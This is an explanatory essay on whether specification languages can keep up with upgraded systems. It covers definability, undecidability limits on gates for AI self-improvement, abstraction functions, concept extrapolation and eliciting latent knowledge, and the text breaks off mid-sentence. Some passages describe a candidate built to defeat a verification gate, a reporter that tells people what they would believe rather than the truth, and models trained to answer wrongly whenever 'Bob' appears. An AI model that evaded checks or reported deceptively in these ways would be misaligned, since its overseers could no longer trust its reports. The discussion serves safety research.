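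This result depends on the axioms. Suppose engineers discovered that this type of pipe is cracked exactly when its pressure has ever exceeded 75 bar, and they added this law to the axioms. The plant with the hairline crack would violate the law, so the pair would no longer show that the old terms cannot define "cracked". The law itself would define it in those terms. People can therefore close an expressive gap by learning something about the world, without adding a new primitive.

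Evert Beth proved in 1953 that Padoa's method can detect every undefinable term in first-order languages, where "every" and "some" range over objects but not over properties. If no pair of situations like the two plants exists, then a definition exists. The proof writes out the axioms twice, once for "cracked" and once for a duplicate word, "cracked*". If no such pair exists, the two copies together imply that whatever is cracked is also cracked*. Another theorem then guarantees a formula that follows from being cracked, implies being cracked*, and uses only the vocabulary the two copies share. That shared vocabulary is the old one, so the formula defines "cracked" in the old terms. Beth's theorem fails for second-order languages, which can also talk about all properties, and it doesn't guarantee that the definition is short enough to use.

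The old language could have handled the microphone if its vocabulary had included *Input(k, t)* for the signal on port *k* at time *t*. Once engineers plugged the microphone into port 4, the language could refer to its recordings and define the controller's crack alarm by giving the number of the program that turns recordings into alarms. But two plants could produce identical signals on every port while only one had a silent crack, so by Padoa's method the language still could not define "cracked". Such a language can define everything the controller responds to and still be unable to define a fault the operators fear. The number of new primitives the operators need depends on how many things they care about that the inputs don't determine, and it need not rise with the number of concepts inside the machine.

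One could start from the vocabulary of physics, with terms for the position of every atom. Cracked and intact pipes differ in where their atoms are, so two plants could not have the same description if only one had a cracked pipe. Someone would still have to decide how large a gap between atoms counts as a crack, and the definition would probably be long. It is often easier to add "cracked" as a new primitive and point at examples. In a related project, some philosophers hoped to reduce the theoretical terms of science to terms for observations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the reductions "proved difficult, if not impossible, to sustain".

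### Requirements that people can state but no program can decide

Several apparent limits on what a language can specify are limits on what a program can check. The plant's language can express "program *i* eventually stops on input *x*" by stating that some number encodes a finished run of *i* on *x*. But no program can decide whether this is true for every *i* and *x*. If one could, another program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite, running forever if the prediction was "stops" and stopping if it was "runs forever".

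Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none has. For example, suppose one controller calculates the right valve setting for every reading. A second controller first runs program *i* on input *x* and calculates the same settings only after that run finishes. The second controller is correct exactly when program *i* stops on *x*, so a program that could always tell whether a controller is correct could also decide whether any program stops on a given input.

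Papers from 2026 apply such results to AI systems that propose changes to themselves, where a gate must accept or reject each change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give a program a score of 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. They prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement in this score and nothing else. Their proof takes an old program with a score of 0 and builds a candidate that runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so it was not an improvement. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. The score can be defined in one sentence, and Moser and colleagues wrote their three main theorems in Lean. A fixed language can therefore express the requirement, even though no gate can reliably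 decide whether a change meets it.

Moser and colleagues also rule out some ways around the result. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals can still fail, because the list may include a candidate whose behaviour depends on the gate's choice. Tossing coins doesn't help a gate that always finishes and errs at most a third of the time, since an ordinary program could try every sequence of tosses and return the more probable verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to build a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

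The troublesome candidate has to run the whole gate inside itself. Suppose the gate scores candidates only on their first *T* steps, and checks a finite list by simulating each one for *T* steps. It can then find an improvement in this time-limited score whenever the list contains one. A candidate can't defeat the gate by running it, because the gate takes more than *T* steps. Real evaluations have time limits, so this kind of self-reference is a weak reason to expect them to fail.

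Another option is to accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that this requirement excludes infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every change that meets the requirement, but no program can list exactly the true improvements, because an old program may score 0 by running forever, and observing it for any length of time can't confirm that it will never stop. Neither this proof nor Gödel's theorem shows that the share of missed improvements rises with capability.

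*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the Löbian obstacle: a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so it cannot fully certify a successor that reasons in the same way. The paper concludes that this obstacle and Rice's theorem constrain self-improvement without ruling it out. Here, too, at least part of what the system would need to prove is easy to state. "This system never proves that 0 = 1" is a sentence of arithmetic, but a consistent system of this kind cannot prove it about itself.

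Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no program can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. The result holds if the rule that makes the changes turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions. The proof treats "the next change leaves its safety status as it was" as a property of a program's behaviour and applies Rice's theorem to it. Gumbau Mezquita keeps the safety property fixed because any system would pass a criterion that changed to suit it.

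Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This doesn't follow. Suppose version *n* of the controller opens the valve at 60 + 1/*n* bar. Every version behaves differently, but one line of algebra proves that they all open the valve at or below 61 bar. Undecidability means no single method can check every possible change, but developers can restrict themselves to changes they know how to check.

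The same paper has a more practical result about a checker that looks only at a fixed set of inputs. Some change will break the safety property on an input outside that set without altering any output the checker observes. The checker therefore can't distinguish the versions before and after the change, much as the cracked and intact plants had identical readings. Testing more inputs would help, but adding words to the specification language would not, because the language can already describe how the two versions differ.

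Choosing the right tests can be impossible to automate. Lu considers a family of programs and a finite list of inputs that separates them, meaning that any two of the programs that agree on the list agree on every input. With such a list and a teacher who gives correct answers, a learner can identify an unknown member of the family with certainty. But no program can produce a separating list for every family, even when each family has only two members. One member might always output 0, while the other outputs 1 only after some computation finishes. A correct list would show whether that computation ever finishes.

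Lists of this kind are easy to find when people know enough about the family of possible rules. Suppose an unknown rule adds up a subset of a number's last three binary digits and outputs whether the sum is odd. There are eight such rules, and the answers for 1, 2 and 4 identify the right one, while the answers for 3, 5 and 6 always leave two candidates. The cooling plant's engineers have three failures to learn from and no guarantee about which formulas for "about to fail" are possible, so their fidelity gap remains.

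A gate may also judge changes statistically, as *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) assumes. Suppose it scores each change, the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow overlapping bell curves, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. If developers expect a million proposals and want to accept at most one unsafe change on average, even if every proposal is unsafe, the gate can pass no more than one in a million unsafe changes. The passing score must then be about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, and only about 87 in a million safe changes would reach it. A gate that could prove half of the safe changes to be safe would pass 500,000 in a million of them and no unsafe changes.

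One simple proof method uses a bound on how fast behaviour can change. If the highest pressure is 10 bar below the limit, and one unit of change in the controller's parameters can raise it by at most 5 bar, then any change smaller than two units is safe. Scrivens tried this method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the gate accepted about 35 per cent of safe changes. The guarantee against accepting unsafe changes depended on estimated bounds. Scrivens takes the line between safe and unsafe as given, so these results concern how to recognise a safe change, not how to define one.

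Time limits protect a gate from self-reference, but they can also lead it to approve updates that reduce the number of tasks a program can solve. Real upgrades could easily run into this problem. Moser and colleagues construct a series of such updates, which can be illustrated with ten tasks. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast on one task but makes it fail another. After five updates, the gate has approved every step, and both scores are 5. The old language can define both scores, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

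## The case that the specification can be extended along with the system

Many upgrades need no extension to the specification, because the old requirements still apply once someone has shown how the new system's states correspond to the old ones. *Proof of correctness of data representations* (Hoare, 1972) supplied the method for showing this. Suppose the cooling plant's software keeps a set of active alarms, each named by a letter. The specification refers only to sets. *Add(a)* puts *a* in the set, *Remove(a)* takes it out, and *Active(a)* reports whether it is there. The first version of the software stores the letters as a string of text, like the character set in the University of Washington's *abstraction functions and rep invariants*.

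The abstraction function maps each string to the set of letters in it. It has to run from strings to sets because "ab" and "ba" both map to {*a*, *b*}. The programmer also needs an invariant, a condition that the stored data satisfy before and after every operation. Here the invariant is that no letter occurs twice, because *Remove* deletes only the first copy of a letter. If the string were "aab", removing *a* would leave "ab", and an alarm that the operator had cleared would still be active.

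Shaw (2025), in *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems*, sets out the three theorems that the programmer must then prove about each operation. For *Remove(a)* they are:

1. The code works in its own terms. Given a string without repeats, it produces a string without repeats that lacks *a* and is otherwise unchanged.
2. Whenever the specification allows the operation, the stored string meets the conditions that the code relies on.
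3. The string that the code produces maps to the set that the specification requires, which is the old set without *a*.

Now an upgrade replaces the string with a row of 26 flags, one for each letter, so {*a*, *c*} becomes 1, 0, 1 followed by 23 zeros. The new abstraction function maps a row to the letters whose flags are 1, and *Remove* sets a flag to 0. The programmer proves the three theorems again for each operation, but the specification stays the same, even though the specification has no term for a flag. Shaw adds that the new version must handle everything the specification can describe. If alarms could also have digits as names, 26 flags would be too few and the proof for *Add* would fail.

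Sometimes a new state could match several old ones. Suppose the specification describes a program that keeps every pressure reading and reports the average, and the upgrade keeps only their count and sum. A count of 2 and a sum of 120 could come from 50 and 70 or from 60 and 60, so no function can recover the old state from the new one. MIT's *Generalizing Abstraction Functions* (2006) solves this kind of problem with history variables, which here would record the full list of readings for use in the proof. The program's behaviour never depends on the list, so the engineers can leave it out of the software they install.

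Engineers can also compare two versions directly, without writing a full specification. *A Relational Program Logic with Data Abstraction and Dynamic Framing* (Banerjee, Nagasamudram and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a module stores a number, and its replacement stores the negative of that number and reverses the sign when a program reads it. If every operation keeps the two stored values opposite, and no outside program can access them directly, then any program that uses the module gives the same outputs with either version. This method suits an upgrade that should only make a system faster, but it is less useful for one that should improve the system's decisions, because the outputs are supposed to change.

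Exact proofs of this sort also combine. If one function maps version 3 to version 2 and another maps version 2 to version 1, applying them in turn maps version 3 to version 1, and the mapping stays exact even across a hundred such upgrades.

### Attacks that nobody has named

A proof can cover dangers that its author never considered. Suppose a flaw in the alarm software let an attacker send a message that ran the attacker's own code. The attacker could make *Active(a)* return "no" immediately after *Add(a)*, which the specification forbids. If engineers have proved that the software meets its specification for every possible message, no such flaw can exist. The proof rules out even techniques that nobody has invented yet, though the specification doesn't mention attacks. Proving even a very weak specification, such as that a program outputs only positive numbers, is enough, because an attacker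 who could run any code could make the program output zero.

The argument depends on an accurate description of the machine, because an attacker may exploit whatever the description omits. It also doesn't exclude attacks that produce only permitted outputs. For example, an attacker might learn a password by timing the program's responses, even if every response is correct. Banerjee and colleagues also leave out timing when they call two versions equivalent.

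The method fails when the old vocabulary has no word for the harm. Suppose an upgraded controller keeps the pressure below 80 bar by opening and closing the relief valve hundreds of times a day. It meets every old requirement, and the proofs are valid, but the repeated swings in pressure slowly crack the pipe. The abstraction function maps the plant to the same three readings whether or not the pipe is cracked. It is supposed to drop differences that don't matter, such as the order of the letters in "ab" and "ba", but this difference matters. Shaw's questions for designers of feedback systems include how well the measured quantity estimates the real state of the process. Someone who asked that about the pipe might realise that the specification needs the word "cracked".

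### Adding words without disturbing the old ones

Adding words to a specification language could change what the old requirements mean. Goguen and Burstall give a condition that rules out one form of this in *Institutions*, a 1992 paper about what different logical systems have in common. They began this work in the late 1970s because computer scientists were using so many different logics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*.

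When engineers move to a new vocabulary, they translate each old sentence *e* into a new sentence *tr(e)*. They can also take any situation *M* described in the new vocabulary and strip out the added information, which gives an old-style situation *old(M)*. Goguen and Burstall require that, for every *e* and *M*,

*tr(e)* is true in *M* if and only if *e* is true in *old(M)*.

Goguen and Burstall summarize the condition as "Truth is invariant under change of notation." Suppose the new language renames *P* as *MainPressure* and adds the term "cracked". In a plant with a main pressure of 60 bar and a cracked pipe, "*MainPressure* is below 80" is true. If we leave out the information about the crack and go back to the old name, we have a plant where *P* is 60, and "*P* is below 80" is also true.

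Engineers can easily break the condition by accident. Suppose the old plant could have only one relief valve, the new plant has two, and the engineers' map from new situations to old ones drops the second. If the first valve is open and the second is shut, "every relief valve is open" is true in the old situation but false in the new one. The engineers can restore the condition by translating the sentence as "every original relief valve is open". But if the author of the requirement wanted all the plant's relief valves to open in an emergency, the unchanged sentence was closer to what they meant. The condition preserves the truth of old sentences about old situations, but people still have to decide how a requirement applies to equipment that is newer than the requirement.

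Goguen and Burstall prove that whatever followed from the old axioms still follows after translation. But a statement that didn't follow from the old axioms may also follow after translation. In a logic that allows empty categories, merely adding a name can cause this. Suppose the old specification allows a plant with no backup pumps. If the extension adds *Pump1* as the name of a backup pump, the extended specification implies that the plant has at least one.

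A conservativeness check looks for new consequences of this kind. To pass it, engineers can show that in every situation that satisfies the old axioms, the new word can be interpreted so that the new axioms are also true. The axiom that a cracked pipe stays cracked passes, because they can treat every pipe as intact. Passing the check also shows that the extended axioms are consistent if the old ones were, since inconsistent axioms would prove every statement about pressure, including false ones.

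But the check doesn't show that "cracked" refers to cracks. The axiom is also true if "cracked" means "more than a year old", because a pipe that is more than a year old stays that way. The controller would then lower the pressure when a pipe passed one year old and do nothing about a crack in a newer one.

Checking two additions separately can also miss a problem that arises only when they are combined. The earlier assumptions that passing 75 bar cracks a pipe and that pressure falls every hour in a cracked pipe imply something new about pressure only when taken together. Each is conservative on its own, the first because we could call every pipe cracked and the second because we could call none cracked. Two teams that each tested one assumption against the original specification would both report success. They would find the problem only if the second team tested its assumption against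 the specification with the first assumption added.

An extension can also fail the check for a good reason. If engineers discover that cracks affect pressure, an axiom that records the discovery should imply something new about pressure. When an extension fails the check, the approver learns that it includes a factual claim as well as a new word, and that the claim needs evidence.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

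The same problem arises when an AI system with a goal learns a better model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a system whose utility function assigns a number to each state in its original model. If the system adopts a new model, the function assigns no numbers to the new model's states. For example, programmers might define temperature by the movement of atoms and tell the system to maintain a certain temperature. The system might then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

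De Blanc maps each new state to the old ones, in the same direction as an abstraction function, but lets the map spread a new state over several old states with weights that add up to 1. The value of the new state is the weighted average of the old values. Suppose the old model has two states, warm, which is worth 10, and cold, which is worth 0. If a new state maps to warm with weight 0.7 and to cold with weight 0.3, its value is

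0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

To find the weights, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let either model replace the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the sensors will show should also match. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a computer search for the maps with the smallest total.

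De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The system believes that the corridor has four squares and then learns that it has five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is worth 1, while every other square is worth 0. The best of ten searches produced these weights, rounded to one decimal place:

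| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end is still worth 1 and the other squares 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand on old square 3, the same weights would make new square 4 worth 1 and the middle square worth about 0.5. It is less clear that anyone who wanted the system on square 3 would count the middle square as half a success.

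De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the system's sensors and motors stay the same, so it doesn't cover an upgrade that adds a microphone. Because it values each new state by averaging old values, every new state must be worth between 0 and 10 if warm and cold are the only old states. If the new model includes a way of heating the room that sets the building on fire, the fire still can't score below 0, so the system must rate it at least as highly as a cold room. The procedure can carry old values over to new states, but someone has to supply the value of any harm worse than everything in the old model.

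The maps also depend only on how the two models behave, not on the labels given to their states. Suppose the old model contains two sealed boxes that look and behave identically, but only the left one holds something valuable. The procedure can't determine which box in the new model should be assigned that value.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that such cases are several problems of different difficulty. Some new models describe the same environment in more or less detail, as when physicists replaced atoms with smaller particles. Mapping the old model's states to the new one's may then work well. In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. For example, a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and very insulting in another, and describing the finger in more detail wouldn't reveal this. A goal can also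 refer to something that doesn't exist, as when somebody tells a system to find a nonexistent sister.

### When an old concept divides

According to *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), people defined death as the stopping of the heart until the twentieth century. That worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and start another one. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons for the many "deaths" they cause. They call it model splintering when features that used to occur together no longer do, and the old label no longer clearly applies. Concept extrapolation is their term for extending the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

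Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that paper, says in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that an old concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. Energy had a recognisable successor after Einstein's theory of relativity. But the everyday idea of a hot or cold day has at least two: the physicist's temperature, which depends on how energy changes with entropy, and the feeling of warmth, which neuroscientists study. A requirement to keep a room "warm" might refer to either.

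With two signs of death that always used to coincide, four rules fit every old case:

| Rule for "dead" | Transplant patient (heart stopped, brain alive) | Patient on a ventilator (heart beating, brain dead) |
|---|---|---|
| The heart has stopped | dead | alive |
| The brain has died | alive | dead |
| Either has happened | dead | dead |
| Both have happened | alive | alive |

The number of rules that fit the old cases rises very quickly with the number of signs. If *n* signs always occurred together, the old cases settle only two combinations, all present and all absent. A rule can classify each of the other 2ⁿ − 2 combinations either way, so 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 2) rules fit. Three signs allow 64 rules and four allow 16,384. An engineer could add any of these rules to a specification as an ordinary definition, and it would pass a conservativeness check.

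Armstrong's group has a benchmark for this problem. In its training pictures, smiling people always appear with the word "happy" and unsmiling people with the word "sad", but later pictures mix the pairings. The AI system has to detect that the face and the word no longer match and produce candidates for what the original labels meant. Armstrong acknowledges that treating this as a choice between only two candidates relies on human judgement about which features matter. In a simpler task with one handwritten digit above another, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be a feature. New pictures help even without labels. If many show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom.

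### Who chooses the extension

When many extensions agree with the old facts, the old specification doesn't determine which one to use. Supporters of extension reply that people need to settle only the distinctions that come up. One answer about the transplant patient reduces the four rules for death to two, and an answer about the patient on a ventilator leaves one. A system can ask for such answers when its candidate rules give different results, and until people answer, it can take only the actions that all the rules permit. With ten signs, people would have to settle 1,022 combinations in the worst case, but many may never occur, and people can settle all of them at once with a short rule such as "the brain has died".

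This is a good reply when there are few new cases and mistakes do little harm. Armstrong says it is easy to construct toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. In his account, it fails mostly because there are too many options and a wrong choice would do too much harm. He therefore regards the difficulty of extrapolation as a question for experiments more than for theory.

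People already make such choices, and Franklin and colleagues point out that much of a parliament's legal work is clarifying concepts for new situations. But the original writers may not have approved of the result. One of Armstrong's favourite successes is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which seems to contradict what the declaration's writers intended. An approver who wanted to keep to those intentions would have rejected it. Choosing an extension can therefore mean deciding whether to follow the writers' purpose, their words or a better principle that later readers find in those words.

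The choice also gives power to whoever makes it. An upgrade's developer who chooses the continuation after seeing the test results can pick one that the upgrade satisfies. Nuclear regulators avoid a similar problem by requiring an analysis on file before a plant is modified. For a new concept, the nearest equivalent would be to agree beforehand on who will settle disputed cases and what evidence they will use.

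Logic offers an extreme example of how much a choice of extension can hide. Gödel proved that a consistent theory of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms. One way to strengthen such a theory is to add the axiom that it is consistent. The new theory has the same limitation, so one can repeat the step. Alan Turing studied these sequences of theories in 1939. He started from a theory *T₀*, added axioms to get *T₁*, *T₂* and so on, then combined all of these into one theory and continued from there.

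Combining infinitely many stages requires a program that lists them, and Turing found that the choice of program matters a great deal. Let *S* be the claim that a certain controller never outputs an unsafe setting, whatever whole number it receives. Suppose the controller always finishes, so anyone can check any single input by running the controller on it. The following steps produce a formal proof of *S*.

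1. Write a program that lists theories. Before it lists theory number *n*, it tests the controller on every input up to *n*. While the outputs are all safe, it lists the ordinary stage *Tₙ*.
2. Let *T* be the combination of all the theories on the list. If the program finds an unsafe output, it lists *T* itself together with the axiom "*T* is consistent". This is circular but legitimate, because a program can refer to its own code.
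3. If the controller were unsafe, *T* would therefore contain the axiom that *T* is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, *T* would then be inconsistent.
4. It follows that if *T* is consistent, *S* is true. The next theory in the sequence consists of *T* and the axiom "*T* is consistent". It can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves *S*.

If the controller is safe, the program lists only the ordinary stages, and the proof is as trustworthy as those stages. If the controller is unsafe, *T* is inconsistent, and the next theory still proves *S*, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. An approver would see the same proof in both cases, and would have to know whether the controller is safe to know whether to believe it. The answer was already built into the program that determined what "everything so far" meant, so adding the axiom that "everything so far is consistent" was less harmless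 than it sounded.

Turing's method works for every true claim of the same form as *S*. In 1962, Solomon Feferman used a stronger principle at each stage, that if the theory proves a formula for each number separately, the formula holds for all numbers. He showed that suitably chosen sequences of this kind prove every true sentence of arithmetic. No program can always make the right choices, because such a program could decide which sentences are true. A conservativeness check doesn't help, because it rejects the ordinary steps as well as the rigged ones. Adding the consistency axiom to a consistent theory always makes a new statement about numbers provable.

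All of these theories use the vocabulary of arithmetic, so the warning applies to adding axioms rather than new vocabulary. Engineers can guard against the problem by fixing a simple list of theories in advance, such as *T₀*, *T₁*, *T₂*, where a counter alone determines the next stage. They would give up the extra proofs, but those proofs relied on choices that nobody could check.

### A hundred small errors

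Extensions that are almost right may still go badly wrong when there are many of them. Suppose each upgrade preserves 99 per cent of the requirements that were still intact, and nobody repairs the rest. After 100 upgrades the intact share is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 per cent. To keep 90 per cent, each upgrade would have to preserve about 99.9 per cent.

Such drift could weaken a goal, as an example using de Blanc's weights shows. Suppose a warm room is initially worth 10 and a cold room 0. At each upgrade, the new warm state maps to the previous warm state with weight 0.99 and to the previous cold state with weight 0.01, and the reverse holds for cold. After 100 upgrades, warm is worth about 5.7 and cold about 4.3. The system would still prefer a warm room, but it would give up much less to get one. De Blanc's own proposal avoids this chain of translations because the programmers would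 specify values in one model they understand and translate them directly into all the others before turning the system on. They would therefore have to anticipate the later models, at least as members of a family they can describe.

The 37 per cent figure also assumes that nobody corrects anything. If each upgrade spoils 1 per cent of the intact requirements but engineers repair 10 per cent of the spoiled ones, the intact share settles at about 91 per cent. Exact proofs, where they are possible, carry requirements over without loss. The calculation therefore matters most for requirements that people carry over by judgement and don't revisit. Even then, the share is a poor guide to safety unless we know which requirements survived, because a plant could keep 99 of its 100 requirements and lose the limit on pressure.

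Comparing each version only with the one before can hide an error. Hospital software might, for example, learn "death" from old cases in which the heart and the brain always stopped together. Its first upgrade records only heartbeats, so "death" comes to mean a stopped heart. When the second upgrade adds brain monitors, the meaning still seems unambiguous because "death" meant a stopped heart in the previous version, so each step looks faithful. A comparison with the original cases would have shown that they fit brain death equally well. Engineers who extend a specification repeatedly should therefore keep the original examples and test every new version against them.

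### Translators that give the same answers

Developers may be unable to write by hand the map from a large neural network's states to the specification's words, so they might have to train a translator. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the resulting problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A second component, the reporter, has access to the system's internal model and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they believe they know the answer.

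An honest translator would base its answer on what the system's model contains about the diamond. A different reporter would predict what people watching the camera feed would believe, and report that. The two agree whenever the people are right, so even a million correctly labelled cases would give no reason to prefer the honest translator. They disagree if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, but people would label that case wrongly, so training would reward the second reporter.

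Developers could favour the simpler of two reporters that fit the data equally well, but the simpler one may be the wrong one. As the system's concepts become less like people's, an honest translator may need to be more complicated, while a reporter that predicts human beliefs needs only a good model of people. This gives the growth claim some support, although it concerns whether the translation is faithful and not whether the language can express the answer, which can be as ordinary as "The diamond is in the vault." Christiano and colleagues described how each of a series of training methods could fail, but they didn't prove that every method must.

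Armstrong is more hopeful. Suppose a system learns from videos of happy people. "Produce videos of happy people" fits the training data best, but "make actual people happy" is also a fairly simple explanation for a system with a good model of the world, and much simpler than one involving share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If developers could rule out the explanation about videos, the next best might be the one they wanted. Armstrong strongly believes this but says it is unproven. It also requires the system to have a concept close enough to human happiness for the intended explanation to be simple.

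Later experiments tested whether a language model's internal activity contains correct answers that its output doesn't. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the models' internal activity. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So people can sometimes extract the right answer from a model that gives a wrong one.

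Probes can also find the wrong thing. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues examined methods that look for a model's knowledge without labelled answers. When the prompts included a fictional character's opinion, the methods often picked out that opinion instead of the truth. Their training objective required only a consistent and prominent feature of the text, and the character's opinion was one.

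Both teams knew the right answers to their questions, so they could count the mistakes. Engineers could do the same for "cracked" by cutting open some pipes, which would give them labels that don't depend on the microphone or on anyone's expectations. A random sample of 20 pipes would expose at least one error about 88 per cent of the time if a translator were wrong about 10 per cent of pipes, but only about 18 per cent of the time if it were wrong about 1 per cent.

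## How specification languages have coped with new concepts in computing

Computing has produced new concepts since the 1950s, and people have repeatedly found that their specification languages had no good way to state requirements about those concepts. If the languages took longer to catch up with each new concept, that would support the growth claim. The measured delay depends on when one starts counting, because a concept can be in use for decades before anyone notices that the languages lack it.

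### Programs that never end

In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to prove that a program turns a correct input into a correct output. An operating system doesn't fit this pattern because it should keep running. People had been sharing computers through such systems since the early 1960s. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, complained that the classical approach ignored programs "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation". It is more useful to require that these programs respond to every request.

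Pnueli adapted a logic of tense that philosophers had developed. With its operators "always" and "eventually", an engineer can write

*always (request → eventually granted).*

Ordinary logic could already express this with variables for times: for every time *t* with a request, there is a time *s*, no earlier than *t*, at which the system grants it. Lamport (2010) writes in *Temporal Logic* that Pnueli's student Nissim Francez used that style in a 1976 thesis. But Owicki and Lamport (1982) explain in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* that explicit times led to complicated formulas that obscured the ideas. Pnueli's new language made such properties easier to state, although it could express less than ordinary logic.

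The simpler language left out some requirements. For example, Pnueli set aside whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. The cooling plant's rule that the valve must open within five seconds is one such requirement. Researchers later added exact time limits to temporal logic.

### A requirement about even steps

By 1980 temporal logic also had the operators "next" and "until". Logicians called it expressively complete because it could express everything that a standard logic of earlier and later moments could. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, showed that it couldn't express the simple requirement that *p* holds at every even step, with no condition on the odd steps. For example, a controller might have to check a sensor at every second step but be free to check it at the others too.

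A formula in which *p* holds at the start and then alternates between true and false is too strict, because it rejects a sequence in which *p* always holds, even though that sequence meets the requirement.

Wolper's proof uses sequences in which *p* holds for the first *i* steps, fails once and then holds forever. If we count from step 0, the failure comes at step *i*, so the sequence meets the requirement exactly when *i* is odd. Wolper proves that a formula with *n* "next" operators has the same truth value on all of these sequences with *i* greater than *n*. This is because each "next" moves one step ahead, while "always", "eventually" and "until" range over many steps without counting them. A formula with five "next" operators, for example, can't distinguish a failure at step 6 from one at step 7. Only the second meets the requirement, so the formula must give the wrong result for one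 of them.

Wolper considered several remedies:

- Allow formulas to introduce a hidden term. The requirement then becomes "there is some *q* that holds at step 0 and alternates after that, and *p* holds whenever *q* does". This is elegant, but the cost of deciding whether a formula is consistent grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials.
- Add an operator that means "at every even step". This is cheap, but it supplies only the one missing requirement.
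- Add an operator for every pattern that a simple kind of grammar can generate. Two rules are enough here: "*p*, then use the second rule" and "anything, then use the first rule". Deciding consistency stays in the same complexity class as before.

*Reasoning about Infinite Computation Paths* credits a 1981 paper by Wolper with both identifying this gap in temporal logic and extending the logic with grammars to fill it, so the remedy came as soon as anyone had noticed the problem. The gap existed because computer scientists had picked a small language for its convenience. Second-order logic, which is older than temporal logic, can talk about sets of steps, including the set of even ones. Büchi had shown in 1960 how to turn its formulas into finite machines that check sequences (Vardi 2025, lecture slides).

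Adding operators to a specification language doesn't always solve the problem that prompted it. Lamport recalls two colleagues who spent days trying to specify a simple queue as a list of temporal formulas. Most people who had such trouble blamed the logic and invented richer logics. Lamport eventually concluded that the problem was writing a specification as a list of properties, because people can't foresee the combined consequences of many separate properties. The published rules for the Alpha processor's memory turned out to allow a program to store an arbitrary value whose only justification was a later read of the same value. More expressive operators would not have closed this fidelity gap.

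*The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1990) sets out Lamport's own remedy, the language TLA. Its formulas can relate each state to the next, so an engineer describes the system as a state machine. A clock's minute hand, for example, follows *min′ = (min + 1) mod 60*, where *min′* is the next value of *min*.

### Memory that several names share

Lisp, a programming language from about 1960, builds lists out of memory cells that contain the addresses of other cells. Two variables can therefore refer to the same cell, so a change made through one also changes what a program reads through the other. Hoare's rules rely on the assumption that changing *x* doesn't affect what is true of *y*, which is false if both refer to the same cell. Rod Burstall was already working on proofs about such programs in 1972.

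Ordinary logic can state that memory cells are distinct, but the formulas get long. Ten cells need 45 inequalities, one for each pair, and a hundred need 4,950. Around 2000, John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic, which Reynolds described in a 2002 paper. In this logic, *P \* Q* means that the memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying *P* and the other *Q*. Nine stars joining the descriptions of ten cells are then enough to state that all ten are distinct.

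The star also lets engineers check a procedure without listing everything it leaves alone. If a procedure *C* takes memory that satisfies *P* and leaves it satisfying *Q*, we can write {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. The logic's "frame rule" then allows the step

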